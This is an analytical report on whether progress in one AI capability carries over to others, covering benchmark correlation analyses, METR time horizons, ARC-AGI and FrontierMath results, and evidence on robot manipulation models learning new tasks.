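Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, chooses the weights so that g accounts for as much as possible of the variance, meaning the spread of scores around their averages. If there are n tests on a common scale and every pair has the same correlation r, the share of variance that g accounts for is:

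(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

With 12 tests, the first principal component explains 8 percent of the variance if the tests are uncorrelated, 54 percent if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and 100 percent if every pair has a correlation of 1.

In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied the method to the scores behind its Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It estimated each missing score from the five closest matches in the data, which may have made the models look more uniform than they are. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its large weights were all positive and similar in size, from 0.30 for a set of difficult science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark.

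Epoch AI found a similar result in a simpler comparison of how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. Benchmarks in the same category therefore rank models only a little more similarly than benchmarks in different ones.

Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark that converts a model's index value into an expected score, so forecasters can use a model's results on a few benchmarks to predict its results on the rest. These predictions can be badly wrong for a highly specialised model, which Epoch AI warns may have a low index value despite being very capable in its own domain.

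The number of factors also depends on which models and tests researchers include. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one. It argues that the method needs a set of tests covering most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and the right one for machines may differ.

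### Why scores can rise together without transfer

Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Language models' abilities in two domains can correlate for a similar reason, if newer models are better at both.

Scores in two domains can rise together even if progress in one doesn't contribute to progress in the other. For example, a company might have one team that works only on mathematics and another that works only on programming, with neither team's work helping the other's subject. If the mathematics scores over four yearly releases were 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the programming scores were 30, 50, 70 and 90, the correlation would be perfect. But if the company closed the mathematics team, programming would continue to improve at the same rate. Making each new model larger could also raise both scores without one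 skill contributing to the other.

Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks spanning a long period show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A fairer test would compare models of similar age and size to see whether the ones that are better at mathematics also write better software.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve everything at once. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. AlphaGo fits the contingent world because it was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, while early language models fit the deep one because they learnt many tasks from general text.

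The second component in Epoch's analysis is only weak evidence for the contingent world, because it was barely larger than one would expect from random data. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or works as an agent, and negative weights to tests of vision and to FrontierMath's hardest tier. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

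Both worlds support the same forecast for a subject that developers are working on, but in the contingent world there is little reason to expect improvement in a subject that nobody is training models for. Either world could also explain the correlation that Playground found between coding and controlling robots.

Epoch suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models have not been trained on and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. But outsiders do not know what developers have trained their models on, so they cannot tell which tests are unusual.

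### Time horizons in different domains

Two abilities can also improve together while remaining at very different levels. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended this measure from software to other subjects, using published scores from nine benchmarks.

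The method assumes that longer tasks are harder for models. If h is the horizon and t is the length of a task, then, leaving aside lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions:

odds of success = e^(β × log₂(h / t))

The slope β describes how strongly task length affects success. It averaged about 0.6 on METR's own tasks. At that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 65 percent of half-hour tasks, 35 percent of two-hour tasks and 14 percent of eight-hour tasks. For benchmarks that reported only a total score, METR assumed the same slope and found the horizon that would produce that score.

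| Domain | Time horizon in early 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | About 50 to 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar rate |
| Tesla's driving software | Measured by a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |

A model that could do 100-minute programming tasks might manage only one or two minutes of ordinary computer use. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was about two years behind programming. If that lag stayed constant, computer use would reach programming's early-2025 level in early 2027.

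Driving was improving too, but too slowly to stay a fixed time behind programming. In the 20 months that Tesla's software takes to double its performance, a domain that doubles every four months improves 32-fold. A forecast of driving based on the pace of programming would have become less accurate every year.

Part of the computer-use gap may come from a minor weakness, inaccurate mouse clicks. The researchers who built one of the two computer-use benchmarks attributed 75 percent of the failures they examined to it. If one weakness causes failures on many tasks, fixing it could quickly make them all feasible. However, METR doubts that clicking explains the poor results on the other benchmark.

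For some subjects the measure does not work. Models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, so video length is a poor guide to difficulty. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR found this surprising because the jobs seemed to require skills similar to those in other software tests.

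The nine benchmarks also did not represent work in general. They barely covered management or nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States. Benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and researchers may prefer domains where they expect progress soon. Both would make growth look more uniform than it is.

METR (2026) repeated in January that time horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on METR's own tasks at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Uncertainty that large could account for a twofold difference between domains, but it is unlikely to account for a 50-fold one.

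### Training on one subject and testing on another

Researchers can separate transfer from common growth by improving a model in one subject and measuring how its performance changes in others. They often start with mathematics because its answers are clearly right or wrong.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models, all of which did very well on recent mathematics benchmarks. It also tested them on science questions, programming, planning and logic, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions. It compared the models using a new Transferability Index, which measures how far gains in one domain carry over to another. Gains in mathematics carried over to other domains in only some of the models.

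Suppose training raises a model's mathematics score by 20 points. If its programming score rises by 5 points, a quarter of the gain has carried over; if it falls by 5 points, the training has caused negative transfer. A forecaster who knows only about the 20-point gain cannot tell which has happened. The mixed results show that mathematical training can help in other domains, but that a high mathematics score does not guarantee it has.

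The tests ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 look almost identical. In both, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a 75-million-parameter model trained only on ARC puzzles. It solved about 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but about 17 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. Combining eight such models raised the scores to about 80 and 22 percent.

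By contrast, Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a far larger model with broad training, scored above 90 percent on both. This fits the idea that breadth of training determines how far success on one task extends to others. But the models also differ in size and in how long they can run on each puzzle, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of breadth.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

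The next test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the grid puzzles with small games. A player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, released it in March 2026, when the best models were doing well on ARC-AGI-2. People could solve every game, but every leading model scored below 1 percent.

Comparing one model's results on both tests shows how abrupt the change was:

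| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 0.26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over 90% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |

The ARC-AGI-2 scores of the four earliest models were reported by their developers and are listed by There's An AI For That. Their ARC-AGI-3 scores come from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, except the score for Opus 4.6, which comes from Buntz's (2026) *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The Decoder had reported 0.25 percent for Opus 4.6 at launch, and this discrepancy shows that differences below 1 percent mean little.

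The two columns use different scales. ARC-AGI-2 counts correct answers, while ARC-AGI-3 also penalises wasted moves. A model's score on a completed level is:

(human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that finishes a level but takes ten times as many actions as a person scores 1 percent for it. This penalty does not explain the early scores. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize planned to stop models after five times the human number of actions, so any completed level would earn at least 4 percent. GPT-5.5's average of 0.43 percent would then mean that it completed at most about 11 percent of the levels, weighted by how much each one counts.

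The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* summarises ARC Prize's review of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models often identified what a single action did but not how the whole game worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 found that one action turned a bucket and another poured paint, but never worked out that it had to line up the bucket before pouring. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris and Breakout. Static grid puzzles do not require exploration, so success on them was no evidence that a model could explore.

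Restrictions on memory also accounted for some of what looked like an inability to play the games. ARC Prize's standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning.

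Progress on ARC-AGI-3 thus followed progress on ARC-AGI-2 after a short delay. Between April and September, OpenAI's models went from 0.43 to 62.7 percent under the standard set-up. In results published on 4 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). In April, success on ARC-AGI-2 did not yet mean that a model could play the newer test's games, but a forecaster who concluded that the two were unrelated would have been wrong within months.

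The short delay does not establish that skill at grid puzzles spread to games. ARC Prize attributed Claude Opus 5's score to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar games.

Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, says this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same type, but his test cannot show what training data Anthropic used.

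The best evidence that ability on ARC-AGI-2 goes with ability on ARC-AGI-3 may be the results of the teams that build the systems. Faisal reports that in ARC Prize's 2026 competitions, Fields Model came first on ARC-AGI-2 and second on ARC-AGI-3, and Tufa Labs did the reverse. The teams' know-how worked on both tests, however much or little their programs had in common, which would be spillover by method.

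### FrontierMath and open Erdős problems

FrontierMath's Tier 4 consists of research-level problems whose answers are known to their authors. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro led with 31 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6 percent and in September solved the last problem that no model had solved.

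A natural neighbouring task is solving research problems whose answers nobody knows. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all open in August 2026. A model is allowed up to $300 and 72 hours for each conjecture. A pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none.

The drop from 97.6 to 3 percent exaggerates how much the mathematics differs. For the Erdős problems, a model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This can be a huge task. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's conjectures, the ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to derive a result that Lean's library lacked. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) warn in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the scores may therefore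 substantially understate mathematical ability.

The budget also limited how many problems Astra solved. Epoch solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. Every successful attempt at those three cost more than $300, and the most expensive cost $1,384. Even so, 63 of the 68 conjectures remained unsolved after Epoch had spent over $220,000 across all its attempts.

Another research project, First Proof, tested an intermediate case, using ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own work but not published. The models could write ordinary proofs, which referees judged. Adamczewski and Bloom report that on seven of the ten problems, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade. This suggests that success declines gradually as problems get further from Tier 4, though First Proof used problems chosen to have short proofs.

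Comparing a solved test with a neighbour chosen because machines fail it also creates a selection effect, which makes spillover look rarer than it is. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked the 68 from those still unsolved after people had tried AI on them for months, so the set excluded any that Astra's predecessors could solve easily. Similarly, a new benchmark attracts attention if the best models do badly on it.

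Newer results suggest that many of the problems just took longer to solve. By 29 October, people or machines had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs that month. OpenAI's work did not follow Epoch's budget, so the 17 is not directly comparable with Astra's 2. But a forecaster who took the 3 percent as a lasting limit would have been too pessimistic after two months.

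Progress on one problem may be weak evidence of progress on the next. Bloom chose the problems so that solving one would not immediately solve another. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two different pairs have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom say that a single new insight might answer all seven, but that this would be surprising.

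## Whether robots that learn one manipulation task learn others more easily

In October 2019 OpenAI announced that a robot hand had solved a Rubik's cube, a puzzle most people find hard. Because of how OpenAI had trained it, the hand could not fasten buttons or tie shoelaces, though a viewer could easily have expected it to. Today's household robots learn differently, and there is now good evidence that they are easier to teach a new task once they have learned many others. The evidence that they can do a new task without being taught it is much weaker.

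### The Rubik's cube hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) explains that ordinary software worked out how to solve the cube. The software reduced every solution to two kinds of movement: turning the top face by 90 degrees, and flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. The hand had to make these movements without dropping the cube, so it showed dexterity rather than skill at puzzles.

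The researchers gave their best system ten trials on the same sequence of 43 movements. It completed at least half of them in six trials and all of them in two. They concluded that it could solve a cube needing 15 face turns 60 percent of the time, and one needing 26 turns, the most that any cube requires, 20 percent of the time. If each movement is equally likely to fail, a system that finishes 20 percent of the time gets about 96 percent of them right. These results depended on a cube with sensors that reported how far each face had turned. When the system had to judge this from camera images, it got halfway in two trials and never finished the sequence.

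OpenAI's system was trained by reinforcement learning, only in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. As it improved, the software varied the simulated physics and appearance more widely. The real hand could then cope with disturbances absent from training, such as a rubber glove, fingers tied together and prods from a plush giraffe, although the researchers did not measure how well it coped.

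The network that controlled the hand could not be used directly for another task, such as fastening a button. Its inputs were estimates of where the fingertips were, how the cube lay and what angles its faces should reach, and none of these describes a button. OpenAI trained a separate network to turn a plain block to requested positions. The same method worked for both objects, so some of the progress carried over through the method. The new block-turning network reached an average of 32 positions in a row, up from 18.8 for OpenAI's previous one.

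Changing the equipment could sharply reduce success even at the same task. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the previous block-turning network on their modified hand, the average number of positions it reached fell from 18.8 to 4. Each average comes from only ten trials, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

Most robots that do chores today learn instead by imitating recordings of people operating them.

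### How a vision-language-action model works

Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. They then train it on recordings of robots to predict what the operator made the robot do next. Physical Intelligence trains its model π0.7 to maximise the average value of the following expression, which leaves out some details:

log π(a | o, C)

Here o stands for recent camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, C is a prompt such as "fold the shirt", and a is the next short stretch of movement in the recording. The value is high when the model assigns a high probability to the recorded movement in that situation. The expression is the same for every task, so one model can be trained on recordings of shirts, dishes and doors. The cube network could not have been trained on this mix, because its inputs described only a cube.

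Google's RT-2 could handle unfamiliar objects in new kitchens, but its movements were jerky. In one video, the gripper lurched back and forth with a strawberry for several seconds before getting it into a bowl. Understanding AI explains that the model produced strings of numbers, each specifying where the gripper should move, how it should turn and how far it should open. After the robot moved a few inches, Google sent the model a new image, and the model produced another string. Robots ideally need about 50 commands a second, but the smallest version of RT-2 produced about five, and the larger ones were slower.

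Newer models have a separate part for movement. π0.7 combines a vision-language model of 4 billion parameters with an "action expert" of 860 million. The action expert can use everything the vision-language model extracts from the images and the prompt, and it plans a stretch of movement at once. Physical Intelligence's models can generate up to 50 commands together, so the robot does not have to pause between them.

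The shared-learning argument could apply to robots because many tasks share movements, such as pinching and lifting the edge of a cloth. A model can learn these movements only if the recordings it trains on are varied enough, and RT-2's recordings came from just 13 robots. Open X-Embodiment, a dataset pooled from many laboratories, contains over a million recorded movements by 22 kinds of robot, according to the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The dataset's makers hoped a robot could learn from recordings of other robots.

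Pooling data can cause problems when operators do the same task differently. If some fold a shirt's sleeves in first and others start by folding the whole shirt in half, a model that blends the two methods may make a movement that no operator would make. Physical Intelligence therefore labels its recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. The user can then ask for a fast attempt of the highest quality without mistakes. With these labels, the company can train on clumsy and failed attempts without teaching the robot to imitate them. Some prompts also include a picture of how the scene should look a moment later.

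Physical Intelligence acknowledges that earlier models of this type could not do new tasks. Without fine-tuning, they often struggled even with tasks in their training data.

### Holson's household tasks

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (September 2025), Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson warned against concluding that a robot that can fold laundry can do anything. He argued that folding happens to suit robots without touch or fine finger control. He challenged roboticists with 15 household tasks that he thought would require new abilities, such as sensing force or moving individual fingers. Each entry had to be an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working by itself, though the robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had.

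The table shows who had done each task by the time he published a second list early the next year:

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Round-knob push door: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: nobody | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up a dress shirt: nobody |
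| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier version |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks: Sunday | Use a dog poop bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: nobody |
| Wet tasks | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

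Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks. The company counts only ten, because its robot peeled the orange with a metal tool and the rules forbid tools. For the key task, Holson had wanted someone to drop a bunch of keys into the robot's hand, but the company's robot picked its key up from a table.

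The company published its results on 22 December in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). It fine-tuned a model based on π0.6, the predecessor of π0.7, and most tasks needed less than nine hours of data. The company reported that the robots succeeded in 52 percent of attempts on average and got 72 percent of the way through the tasks. It also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no pretraining on robot data, which never completed a task and averaged 9 percent progress.

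This is spillover after adaptation, because Physical Intelligence collected about eight hours of data on socks and trained the existing model on it before the robot turned a sock inside out. A forecaster who saw the result could reasonably expect the company to teach its robots another chore of similar difficulty within weeks, but had no reason to expect that the sock robot could already do that chore.

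Experience with other tasks mattered a great deal in this comparison, since a few hours of data were useless to the model that lacked it. Nine hours is enough for 270 demonstrations of a two-minute task. But the nine hours do not include pretraining, and the comparison does not show how much more data the model without that experience would have needed to catch up.

### What Holson got wrong

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*, Holson wrote that robots did nearly all the tasks within three months, "about a year and three months faster" than he had expected. He told Scientific American that he had expected robots to do some bronze tasks in the first month or two, silver and gold tasks over the next six months, and the hardest tasks after a year or a year and a half.

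The accounts agree if the first refers to finishing the list. He expected that to take up to 18 months, and the list was nearly finished in three, 15 months early. But on the same timetable, an ordinary silver or gold task was solved at most about five months early, and the bronze tasks were solved roughly on time. "A year and three months" therefore overstates his error on most of the tasks.

He gave both accounts after seeing the results. His original post put dates on only two tasks, and neither date had proved wrong when he posted his second list. He expected a robot to get through the round-knob door by December, and IHMC Robotics claimed that medal in October. He thought the dress shirt was three to ten years away, and that medal was still unclaimed.

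Holson misjudged what the tasks required. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what a robot could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had thought inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors, but Physical Intelligence's robots had none. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reprints a fuller admission, evidently also by Holson. In it, the writer says he had also expected the key and sock tasks to need hands with many fingers, and cleaning a gripper to need a robot designed to get wet.

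Cameras on the wrist, close to the fingers, seem to provide some of the information that touch would. When a robot presses a knife into bread, the camera shows the bread squashing, and the model can learn from that how hard to push. This weakens Brooks's argument that robots need touch for dexterous work, but it does not refute it, because the robots failed almost half the time and touch might make them more reliable.

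Hardware did stop the robot from hanging up the dress shirt. Physical Intelligence says the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve, and that the company intended to fix this in its next design. Holson had anticipated this problem. His original post gave the need for a strong, dexterous hand small enough to fit in a sleeve as one reason to expect a long wait.

After the results, Holson changed his estimate for useful home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. He still expects reliability and safety to take a long time. A robot that turns one sock inside out might fail with another sock, on another table or in different light. He estimates that each step towards handling such changes takes about ten times as much data.

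His second list tests abilities that the first left out. Some tasks require speed, such as catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail and throwing a yo-yo. Others require the whole body or close cooperation with a person, such as getting into a car or carrying a coffee table through a door. He also tightened one standard after readers complained that robots were waving sponges around without cleaning much. A robot must now wipe up a large ketchup spill and leave no residue.

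### Pretrained robots against specialists

Physical Intelligence compared its model with a weak alternative that had no pretraining on robots. A developer deciding how to build a laundry robot would also want to know whether a pretrained model beats a system trained only for laundry. The Toyota Research Institute tested this kind of comparison with unusual care. It pretrained models on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, including more than 500 tasks it had recorded itself. It then ran 1,800 real trials with the systems in random order, and the judges did not know which system they were watching.

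Once fine-tuned for each task, the pretrained model did better overall than the specialists, most clearly when conditions differed from those in training. Of 16 simulated tasks included in its pretraining, it was significantly better on three under normal conditions and on ten under changed conditions.

Pretraining also helped with long tasks that were not in the pretraining data, such as setting a breakfast table, slicing an apple and installing a bicycle's brake rotor. On the breakfast table task, the fine-tuned model got further with 15 percent of the demonstrations than the specialist did with all of them. In simulation, the pretrained model needed less than 30 percent of the task data to match the specialists.

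These gains depended on fine-tuning. Without it, the pretrained model did not significantly beat the specialists in any of eight comparisons on real robots, and it was significantly worse in three, even though its training had included all the tasks compared. The researchers later found an error in how they had prepared the pretraining data, which may have worsened the model's results without fine-tuning.

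Fine-tuning could also reduce performance. On one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded 33.5 percent of the time, well below both the specialist and the version without fine-tuning. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never moved from its starting position. The problem did not appear under changed conditions, so an inability to turn cups probably does not explain it.

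The researchers also varied the amount of pretraining. When they used only 15 percent of the data for a new task, performance rose steadily as they pretrained on a quarter, half and then all of Toyota's tasks. Adding Open X-Embodiment's recordings from other robots raised it further. When they had plenty of data for the new task, a model with less pretraining could be good enough. As with the Amazon reviews, data from elsewhere is most useful when data on the task is scarce.

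Toyota's researchers were testing their own models, but their precautions make the results more convincing than a demonstration video. They deliberately chose hard tasks, so the success rates are useful for comparing systems but of little help in judging whether robots are ready for use. The tests compared individual trained models, and training the same system again might have changed some results.

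### New robots, new gestures and new homes

In 2026, companies announced stronger forms of spillover, each new in a different respect. All the figures in this table come from the companies themselves.

| Model | What was new | Extra data for it | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7 (Physical Intelligence) | Folding T-shirts on a robot never trained on laundry | None | Matched expert operators' first attempts |
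| GEN-1.5 (Generalist AI) | Ten short gestures | One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 59% success |
| GEN-1.5, after brief training | The same ten gestures | About five minutes per gesture | 83% success |
| Helix 2.5 (Figure) | Homes, furniture and objects | None | 56% success at whole tasks |

Physical Intelligence had trained π0.7 to fold laundry, but only on other robots. A different arm has to reach and turn differently to make the same fold, so the model could not just repeat the movements it had learned. The expert operators are a sensible comparison because they also knew how to fold laundry and were using this robot to do it for the first time. But people improve with practice, so matching their first attempts is a modest standard.

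The company also reports that π0.7 can make espresso and fold boxes without extra training for each task, and that it matches more specialised models on some tasks. If so, it improves on Toyota's 2025 model, which needed fine-tuning to beat specialised models. But π0.7 had already been trained on these tasks, so the results do not show that it can do new ones.

Loading a sweet potato into an air fryer was a better test of a new task. The robot's movements carried over from other tasks, but it needed a person to talk it through the job one step at a time. The company can then use those instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the steps, so that the robot can work alone.

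GEN-1.5 comes closest to learning a task as a person might, by seeing it once. Bai (2026), in *Il robot impara gesti osservando per pochi secondi*, explains that a user records a demonstration with two hand-held grippers, or takes one from the robot's earlier work, and puts it in the model's prompt. The model then tries the task without changing its parameters. This resembles direct spillover because the model gets no further training, but it still receives data on the new task, so it fits better under adaptation.

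Generalist AI says it did not design the model to learn this way and cannot say exactly why it does. The ten tests included opening zips, unscrewing jars and taking banknotes from a wallet. The company had not deliberately put these in the pretraining data, although similar movements could have appeared in recordings from homes, warehouses and factories. Each gesture lasts a few seconds, whereas a chore may need dozens in a row. If failures are independent, a robot that succeeds at each gesture 59 percent of the time will complete two in a row 35 percent of the time. The company also says that skills learnt from a prompt are more fragile than those learnt by fine-tuning.

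Gulf News reports that Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that were not part of its training. The robot tidied living rooms, put away folded towels and made beds. For each task, Figure used the same fixed version of the system in every home, so the test doesn't show whether a robot that can make beds can also fold towels.

Figure says that pretraining on its recordings of human behaviour raised success at whole tasks from 9 to 56 percent, which is still too low to be much help to a family. It is unclear whether this comparison covered all 30 homes. Sunday found a similar pattern with Memo, so two companies with different robots have reported that broad pretraining helps a robot use a skill in a new home.

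In October, fine-tuning was still the usual way to give a robot a new job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes partners who followed the same process for problems ranging from inside-out clothes to food that would not stay in a scoop. They collected demonstrations, trained a model, tested it and used its failures to decide what to record next. One partner, Almond, spent four days on this before its robot could smooth the edges of spacers used to build more robots. Customers would have little need for this process if a single demonstration were enough for paid work.

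### Independent tests

Outsiders have trouble checking these claims because testing robots is slow and expensive. One attempt to check them is RoboArena, a community-run service that compares pairs of robot models and gives each model a rating like a chess player's (*How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, from the newsletter It Can Think). The ratings show which models do better than others, but not whether the best one is good enough for a chore. Volunteers run the tests, and the newsletter's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams often left their assigned evaluations unfinished, which it discusses as a sign that teams had begun to game the benchmark.

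*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found humanoid robots fail at roughly 88 percent of household tasks, a much worse figure than the companies give. That is compatible with Physical Intelligence's 52 percent success rate, since that company trained its robots for each task and did not use humanoids. An overall failure rate also depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose and whether the robots have practised them.

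The 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games included practical events as well as races. Jonathan Roberts of QUT, an Australian university, considers the practical events the true test of whether humanoids are becoming useful. In these events, robots struggled with small imperfections, such as a cable at the wrong angle, an object slightly out of reach or a package that shifted. Roberts thinks the hardest part is recognising that something has gone wrong and deciding what to do next. A robot needs this ability for almost any chore, so improving it could help with many tasks at once.

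Anthropic tested whether general language models could provide some of this judgement. The models did far worse when they controlled a robot directly than when a vision-language-action model handled the movements. When supervising the robot model, newer language models were better at recognising when a proposed movement would fail, but they still interfered too much, and the combination did worse overall than the robot model alone. The strongest language models helped with tasks that the robot model could not do alone. General knowledge may therefore help robots most with tasks unlike those they were trained on.

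### Epoch AI's review

In February 2026 Epoch AI published a review of 14 tasks for autonomous robots. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, considered the best robot for each task, whatever its shape, and rated how close the task was to commercial use:

| Stage | Industrial | Household | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | |
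| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish | |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages | Folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom | |
| Pilot use | | | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Commercial use | Picking and placing varied items | | Working underwater |

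Rivière and Denain conclude that transfer "should not be assumed" unless someone has explicitly shown it. In the key-turning task from Holson's challenge, for example, Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a lockbox and a door, but nobody had shown it opening any other lock, which a person would hardly consider a different task. The robot also turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests to the reviewers that it had learnt those particular locks.

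The evidence was better for folding laundry and tidying bedrooms. A robot using π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. An earlier model, π0.5, learnt from about 104 homes. It then tidied new homes almost as well as a model trained in those homes, though it often needed more than one attempt. But even for laundry, Physical Intelligence reported a success rate of 95 percent on T-shirts and shorts and 75 percent on harder items such as jeans.

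DYNA Robotics had the strongest record of real use. The company says its robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99 percent were acceptable. Those clients only needed towels folded, so the robots could be useful without other skills. A household robot has to cope when its owners buy a new duvet or move the furniture, so Rivière and Denain regard transfer as the main obstacle in homes, but not in factories or warehouses that people can arrange around the machine.

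Their rule is sound advice about what a robot can do now, but it does not predict how long transfer will take. π0.7 folded shirts on an unfamiliar robot two months after the review, and GEN-1.5 and Helix 2.5 followed, so anyone who read the review in February and assumed that such results were years away was wrong. Seeing a robot unlock one door was still no evidence that it could unlock others.

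The reviewers also saw signs that in robotics, as in language modelling years earlier, adapting a pretrained model was starting to work better than building a specialist one. They cited Toyota's comparison and noted that every leading company working on the hardest tasks used pretrained models. The manipulation tasks already in commercial use were simpler, and purpose-built systems handled them well. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, picks and stows thousands of kinds of object at close to human speed, but it works in a closed area and relies on human help for items it can't handle.

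Navigation was the most advanced of the three areas. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without trouble, but a hand that misses a glass by that much fails to grasp it. A moving robot also rarely has to control how hard it presses on anything, and navigation skills learnt in simulation carry over to reality more reliably. Robots were carrying passengers through Narita Airport and supplies through hospitals, but most robots working inside buildings stayed in fixed places that their operators had mapped, and the reviewers found that transfer to new buildings was largely untested.

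## Whether driving in one place carries over to other places and machines

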